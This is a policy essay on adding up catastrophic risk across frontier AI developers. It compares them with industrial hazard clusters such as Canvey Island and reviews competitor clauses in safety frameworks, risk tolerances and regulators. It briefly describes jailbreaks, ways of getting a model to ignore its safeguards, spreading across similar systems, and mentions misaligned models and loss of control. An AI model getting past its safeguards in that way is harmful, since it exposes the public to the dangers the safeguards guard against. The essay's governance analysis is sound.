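| OpenAI | It would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one | A model that is otherwise too dangerous to release may become releasable |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | It may justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models | A release becomes easier to justify |
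| Meta | Its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular kind of attack | The threshold may no longer apply |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (now replaced) | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without equivalent ones | Safeguards may become weaker |

OpenAI had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". DeepMind's earlier version had no such provision.

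Under a rule like Meta's, the threshold applies only to a model that uniquely enables an attack. If two developers have equally dangerous models, neither model is unique in this way, so the threshold would apply to neither developer, even though the public might be much safer if both held back.

Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise gradually without anyone noticing. If developers were allowed to release any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the existing risk, ten permitted releases could raise the total to about 2.6 times its original level.

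The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This concern is reasonable, since a rule that drives the most careful developer out of business might increase the total risk. But a company worried about losing customers also has an interest in finding that it adds little to that risk.

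HSE used a form of marginal reasoning at Canvey when it approved new refineries that would raise individual risk from 130 to 140 in a million, but it had first calculated the total risk and required improvements at the existing plants. A developer can compare its model with a rival's without doing either. British law also did not let an operator take fewer precautions because its neighbours were dangerous, whereas these clauses may let a developer do so.

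### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on what several developers do, so if one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated the precautions it plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing protection.

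The policy also sets requirements for when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its rivals' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

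Under this procedure, Anthropic has to consider the risk from the whole industry, which the operators at Canvey never had to do for the island. The extra approval may also make it harder to use a rival's behaviour as an excuse. But the policy sets no limit on total risk beyond which the company must stop adding to it.

Three further commitments depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

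| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
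| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which may be when the total risk is highest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but leaves the decision to itself. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

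Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause may reduce the risk one developer adds, but it doesn't limit the risk from the others.

### A tolerance for society as a whole

Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They would prefer to express it as the yearly probability of a given amount of harm. As long as severity remains hard to measure, they would accept a probability attached to a described event, such as a 10 percent yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want developers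 to set and publish their own tolerances after consulting the public and any regulator able to advise.

This interim arrangement could turn a limit for society into a limit for each company. Suppose five developers each apply the 10 percent figure to their own models, and their risks are independent. If each reaches that limit, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. To keep the total at 10 percent, each developer's risk could be only about 2.1 percent.

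The industrial limits that these researchers cite do not cap total risk. Campos and colleagues give the American aviation limit as an example of a regulator setting a tolerance, but it is a rate per flight hour, so if flight hours double, the number of accidents it allows also doubles. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear limits that apply to each plant. A similar limit for each AI model or developer would also let total risk grow as their number increased.

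To divide a society-wide risk tolerance among developers, someone would have to estimate every developer's risk in the same terms and choose a rule for setting the shares. Equal shares would allow a small company as much risk as one with a billion users. Shares based on use would resemble the British scrutiny levels for ports, which rose with the tonnage of dangerous goods. A regulator would then have to decide whether a developer could gain a larger share by attracting more customers.

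Anthropic recommends another approach, in which third parties oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must provide risk analyses and judge whether their arguments for safety are adequate. National regulators could do this, preferably with harmonised standards, or auditors could start on a voluntary basis. Such a body could hold every developer to the same standard, but it would still have to decide what to do if each developer's argument was adequate and the combined risk was too high.

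In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in November. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that these choices matter enormously when many organisations can build powerful systems.

### Who could hold the total

The European Commission is probably in the best position today to gather information from several competing developers and act on it. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and those that sign must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers.

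The Commission may find this information hard to add up. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code lets a developer express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a position on a grid of likelihood and impact, or as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. The Commission could combine two estimates given as numerical ranges, but not two ratings of "moderate". The code also requires a safety margin for such things as later improvements in a model, weak testing and safeguards that people get around. This margin allows for what a developer may have misjudged about its own model, not for the risk from other developers.

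California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A developer that relaxes its safeguards under a clause about rivals could argue that it has followed its framework, even if the total risk has risen.

In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed an international compact covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Governments could use such a compact to collect information from developers in different countries. They would also need to agree on a limit for the developers' combined risk, or on a body with the authority to set one.

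The same month, Claims Journal reported that nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The court could grant or refuse that request without estimating the five developers' combined risk. If it refused, nobody would have to calculate that risk when another developer entered the field.

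## Whether frontier AI developers are a comparable cluster

Until HSE investigated Canvey Island, nobody had the job of adding up the risks that different operators there imposed on the same homes. There may likewise be nobody with the job of adding up the risks that frontier AI developers impose on the public. Several writers have described parts of this problem, comparing the developers with banks, airlines and laboratories that experiment on dangerous viruses. The comparison with neighbouring chemical plants is an inference from their arguments and from the industrial record.

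### The case for the comparison

AI developers fit the definition of a cluster better than refineries do. A fire at a Thurrock refinery could threaten Canvey but not Rotterdam, whereas an AI system sold worldwide could contribute to harm almost anywhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that limits on AI risk may have to count harm in every country. If so, nearly everyone is exposed to all the developers at once.

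There are also few frontier developers. A blog post called *marginal risk is bs* puts the number between three and ten, depending on how one counts, and uses this to argue against the idea that one more developer hardly matters. If ten developers pose equal risks, each accounts for about a tenth of the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction is probably still unacceptable.

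Each developer mostly judges its own models by its own limits. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) compares this with banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors could make individual banks stronger but lacked good tools for dangers that built up across many banks. Mehta argues that reviewing AI models one at a time leaves the same gap, because no single developer can see what is happening at all the others.

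Developers already consider each other's risks, though mainly to judge how much risk they add themselves. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found signs of this in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025, including those of Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers.

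A disaster at one company would also hurt the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the industry, and calls this shared reputational risk a collective action problem. Each company would bear the full cost of its precautions but share the benefit with its rivals.

No public body appears to be responsible for estimating the developers' combined risk. The situation looks much like Canvey's before 1976, with few operators, the same public exposed to all of them, risks judged separately and nobody responsible for the total. This comparison is an inference, but published work on AI supports each part of it.

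### The case against it

Industrial regulators can define the area in which they are protecting people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that American regulators consider the risk a nuclear power station poses to individuals within one mile and to the population within fifty miles. HSE assessed five districts on Canvey. An AI regulator has no such area to study, and no local council could represent the people exposed.

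There is also little record of failures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says the main argument against numerical limits is that risk is hard to estimate, because there have been few incidents and estimates have to rest mostly on models and expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control. The technology also changes too fast for old records to stay useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, estimates that the length of task an AI system can complete alone doubles about every four months.

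This objection is strong, though the industrial analysts had a milder version of the same problem. Nobody at Canvey had a record of large methane releases over a town, but they could build an estimate from records of smaller faults, such as stuck gauges and leaking pipes, which had happened many times and would probably happen at a similar rate the next year. AI has no equally good records. Small incidents are becoming common, and Trout and colleagues trace a rise in severity from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But the frequency of bad refund advice is a poor guide to how often a model will help somebody build a weapon.

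Two more objections come from how industrial regulation works, not from published writing on AI. First, Canvey's refineries needed planning permission, which ministers could revoke if compensation was paid. A frontier developer in the United States needs no comparable permission to train a new model, so an authority that found the total risk too high would have no permission to refuse. Second, industrial risk falls with distance. HSE could advise against new homes within a kilometre of the methane terminal, and Dutch planners could move hazardous firms away from housing. Moving people away from an AI developer would not protect them from a system that works over the internet.

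The lack of distance makes the industrial remedies harder to copy, but the risks still add up. If anything, adding them up matters more, since a family on Canvey might at least have lived far from some of the plants.

A more basic difference is that a plant either adds to its neighbours' danger or leaves it unchanged, while an AI developer might reduce it. One reply to *marginal risk is bs* objects that people who build these systems think they are improving the odds of a good future. A developer might, for example, discover a safety method that all its rivals adopt. If some developers do lower the total risk, adding up every developer's risk will overstate it. A regulator should ask for evidence, such as which methods rivals have adopted, because every company would like to believe that it lowers the total.

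Competitive pressure can also make one developer's risk depend on how fast its rivals move, whereas a storage tank's leak rate does not depend on how fast neighbouring firms work.

### A measure, an exposed group and a list of sources

British and Dutch authorities could add up industrial risks because five conditions held well enough. They had a common measure of risk, knew who was exposed, and had a list of the sources. Most accidents at one plant were unrelated to accidents at the next, and somebody had the power to act on the total.

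AI developers have no common measure of risk. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks mostly leave the tolerable risk undefined, and that capability thresholds are hard to turn into probabilities. The thresholds can also be hard to define. In April 2026 and again in July, Anthropic changed its definition of the point at which AI automates AI research, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

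Cyberattacks may be the first danger for which risk estimates are good enough to add together. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps and estimates how likely each step is to succeed without AI. Analysts then use an AI model's test scores to estimate how much it would help. Researchers have built nine cyberattack risk models this way. Calculating a real total from such models would require companies and governments to share what they know. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on likely attackers.

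The figures would also have to cover the same period. A yearly limit suits a company's budget, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. If one developer counts only harm within twelve months of a release and another counts all later harm, their figures can't meaningfully be added together.

For a catastrophe that could reach everyone, the exposed group is the world's population, so the calculation is simpler than in Rijnmond, where analysts had to work out the risk for every square on a map. For smaller harms, the group varies. Bad medical advice from an AI product endangers that product's users, and Williams and colleagues expect this kind of risk to grow with the number of users. An attack on an electricity network endangers its customers, whether or not they use AI. An authority could therefore meet this condition, but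 only after choosing which harm to add up.

There are few main developers, although the number depends on how they are counted. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks when Williams and colleagues counted them. If each developer had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be about 1 in 3,300 a year for three developers and 1 in 770 for thirteen. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the individual risks.

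It is harder to decide what counts as a source. Other companies can adapt a developer's model and build it into their own products. Ziosi and colleagues note that this blurs the line between producers and users, and that there is no standard way to list what each product depends on. Developers also often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. An inspector could count the tanks on Canvey, but would need a developer's help to find a model it uses only internally. Any list would also go out of date as new developers entered the field.

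### Ten developers and one shared flaw

Suppose that ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a global catastrophe. This figure, like all the others in this example, is invented. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year is

P = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰,

or very nearly 1 in 1,000. Over ten years the ten developers run the risk a hundred times in all. The chance of getting through all hundred is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent, which leaves about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

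Yearly chances of a catastrophe can be combined even though it can happen only once, just as insurers combine yearly chances of death. Each year's figure is the chance of catastrophe in that year if none has happened before, so the chance of surviving ten years is found by multiplying together the chances of surviving each year. The plain sum of the yearly risks again overstates the danger, though hardly at all when the risks are small.

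Suppose all ten developers use the same training method, and a flaw in it is the only possible cause of catastrophe. Either all ten systems fail in the same year or none does. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000, the same as for one developer, and the chance over ten years is about 0.1 percent.

The truth could easily lie between these two cases. In the table below, each developer's own risk stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, and only the part that comes from the shared flaw changes.

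| Part of each developer's risk that comes from the shared flaw | Yearly chance of catastrophe, per million | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Half | 550 | 0.55% |
| Nine tenths | 190 | 0.19% |
| All | 100 | 0.10% |

There are good reasons to expect some overlap in risk between developers. Mehta notes that a problem could affect several of them through such links as similar model designs, overlapping training data, common cloud providers and staff who move between companies. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on one company's system and then on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its review.

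Mehta proposes that a central body collect reports and look for such patterns, for instance when the same kind of jailbreak succeeds at two or more developers within one reporting period. But the measurements needed to do this don't exist yet, so nobody can say which row of the table is closest to the truth. The equivalent measurements took decades to build in banking.

AI developers do not seem to meet the condition that accidents be roughly independent, but an authority could still make a useful estimate of their total risk. However much the developers' risks overlap, the total lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks, provided that each developer's figure covers every way its systems could contribute to a catastrophe. In the example, the top of this range is ten times the bottom. The Rijnmond analysts accepted an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction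 for most of their final figures.

The total risk could exceed the sum of the developers' individual risks if a catastrophe needs more than one developer's system. Williams and colleagues note that two models with slightly different abilities may do more harm together than either could alone. If each developer tests only its own model, nobody's estimate includes this danger, just as a domino accident between two plants can be missing from both plants' safety studies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms that arise from several AI systems interacting, because it would be hard to show who caused them.

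A shared flaw also makes marginal risk a misleading measure. If all ten systems have the same fatal flaw, any developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own system would leave the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000. If all ten keep their systems running for that reason, the danger remains. An authority that asked each firm only how much risk it added would get a correct answer of zero from each, even though the combined risk is 1 in 10,000.

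The same thing happens when the risks are very large, even if they are independent. A reply to *marginal risk is bs* gives an example in which each developer is 80 percent likely to build a system that could kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and it has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4 percent. A third raises it by only 2.9 percentage points, because the first two have already made disaster likely. The post's author accepted the correction and replied that dividing the total by the number of developers works better when the risks are small.

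Assuming that the risk stays the same every year may matter more than assuming independence. If the combined chance of catastrophe starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles every year, the chance over ten years is about 72 percent, compared with 1 percent if it stays constant. The doubling is invented too, and better safeguards could just as well make the risk fall. But a regulator who approved a total based on this year's figures would need to check it again soon, much as Braine wanted an annual safety audit of Canvey.

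### An authority able to act on the total

The European Commission could use its new powers over general-purpose models if it thought the combined risk was too high, but those powers mainly cover models for sale in Europe. Mehta points out that tools a developer builds only for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime.

Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, could receive developers' reports, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do the technical work. Neither agency can require reports of AI incidents or enforce safety rules about them, so the scheme would have to start as a voluntary pilot. On current evidence, the United States has almost no authority able to act, though Europe has a partial one.

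A new authority might not need a limit on total risk. HSE had none at Canvey and still got the operators to make most of the improvements it wanted. Under Mehta's similar proposal, the authority would follow an index of how fast the leading developers' systems were advancing and tighten every large developer's duties when the index rose quickly. It could use its own judgement but would have to explain its decisions publicly. This would slow the growth of total risk without anyone having to calculate a probability of catastrophe.

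Mehta also warns that such an authority could abuse its power. A government could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities or to punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Mehta suggests legal limits on how officials may use the reports, and an expiry date for the authority's powers unless legislators renew them. The industrial cases offer little guidance on this problem, because Canvey's operators were not building anything that a government might want to take over.

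### Dividing the burden among developers

None of the published proposals described here divides a maximum level of catastrophic risk among AI companies. The applications to AI below are therefore inferences from the industrial rules, although several use measures that others have proposed for different purposes.

At Canvey, HSE gave each operator its own list of improvements. An AI authority could do the same, asking one developer for stronger filters and another for better protection against theft. This would not require a substitute for tonnage or distance, but the authority would need a way to check the work. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to break a model's safeguards, and giving more weight to experts who are independent and have full access. Under his illustrative weights, 200 hours of work by an independent expert with full access to the model would count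 as much as 1,000 hours by one who can only send questions to the finished product.

A developer could game this measure by paying for many hours of testing on weaknesses it has already fixed. Mehta therefore wants to discount repeated tests. A developer could also argue that an expensive precaution is impracticable, and officials who depended on the company's own account would struggle to dispute this. GovAI notes that even Anthropic's new risk reports rely largely on self-reporting. Firm-by-firm duties could start soonest because they don't require a common measure of risk, but they wouldn't limit the total risk.

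An authority could instead divide a permitted total in proportion to activity, as the British scrutiny levels did with tonnage. For AI developers, Mehta's formula for how much damage a misaligned model could do might replace tonnage. It multiplies the computing power used to train the model by scores for how independently the model can act and how many people and systems it can affect. The table uses the formula to divide a permitted total of 100 catastrophes per million years among three invented developers.

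| Developer | Training compute | Autonomy | Reach | Product | Share of the permitted 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 72 |
| B | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 10 |

Mehta designed the formula so that a higher score would require stronger safeguards, which would give developers a reason to understate their scores. If a higher score instead gave them a larger share of the permitted risk, they would want to inflate it, perhaps by training a bigger model than they need or by giving it away to millions of users. Mehta's main defence is a standard table for setting the scores, which auditors could check against the developer's own figures. Under a similar rule for banks, the risk-weighted assets they calculate with their own models cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation.

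The formula has another weakness as a way of dividing a total. It scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day, whereas a site's ammonia is measured in tons, regardless of how much its neighbours store. If every developer's system became twice as autonomous, the autonomy scores would not change, although the public would probably be in more danger.

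Any system of shares must also deal with firms that don't use all of theirs. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually estimating an AI system's risk, divides a risk budget among the system's datasets, hardware and models. It notes that one part can exceed its share while the system stays within budget, because another part uses less than its share. Similarly, firm B could exceed its share by reaching 30 while A stayed at 55, and the total would still be below 100. An authority that cared only about the public's total risk could allow this, but it would have to act quickly if A then rose to its full share.

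A third possibility is to set a stricter limit for each source than for all sources together, as Dutch radiation policy did with its ratio of one to ten. That ratio relied on distance to limit how many sources each person was exposed to. Everyone is exposed to every AI developer, so each developer's limit has to depend on how many developers there are. If the total limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten developers can each have a limit of 1 in 10,000. If an eleventh appeared, the authority would have to tighten the others' limits, refuse the newcomer or accept a higher total, as under the Dutch limits.

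A company could game this rule by splitting into two, each with its own limit, so the authority would have to count everything under common ownership as one source. American regulators of rocket launches avoided a similar problem with definitions when they merged their risk limits. They had set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An operator could no longer gain by moving a risk from one category to another. A single limit for all of a developer's models would work the same way.

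Numerical limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests making this harder by asking different experts about different steps towards a disaster. One expert might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a dangerous virus, and another how much it helps them release it. Neither would know whether their estimate would put the developer over its limit. The company would still choose which attacks to ask about, unless the authority chose them.

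The Dutch also draw one boundary around a whole port. For AI, access rather than distance could define the boundary. The authority could require every system above a certain capability to stay inside secure facilities and allow public access only to weaker ones. Anthropic similarly recommends protecting the most capable systems well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal them. Developers under a credible common regime would not have to treat one another as possible thieves, so a single boundary could cover all of them, as it does the firms in a port.

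A developer could weaken the boundary by calling its best customers trusted partners and letting them inside, much as any supplier to Rotterdam's port can claim a functional link to it. A system inside the boundary could also quickly become dangerous if its owner connected it to the outside world. Mehta's formula therefore always gives a highly capable model a reach above zero, even when its developer has isolated it. If each firm has to meet a limit only for its own leaks, a boundary of this kind has the same gap as the Dutch safety contours.

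The last industrial model is Chemelot's single permit for many companies. Frontier developers have no shared site, so they would need a shared legal body that was responsible for all of them and had power over each. The closest published idea comes from Trout and colleagues, who suggest that the developers might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, to cover disasters too large for ordinary insurance. The mutual would pay for harm but would not decide what members may build, and no payment could repair the worst catastrophes. But members who had to pay for one another's accidents would have good reason to inspect one another's safeguards.

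A developer could get around a shared permit by moving its riskiest work to an affiliate outside the group, much as a Dutch chemical firm can escape the major-accident rules by transferring some activities to a neighbour. It could also hide problems from the shared body so that its competitors don't learn about them. AI developers, unlike Chemelot's companies, would also be joining as rivals. A developer that thought itself safer than the rest might prefer to stay out, leaving the more dangerous ones under the permit.
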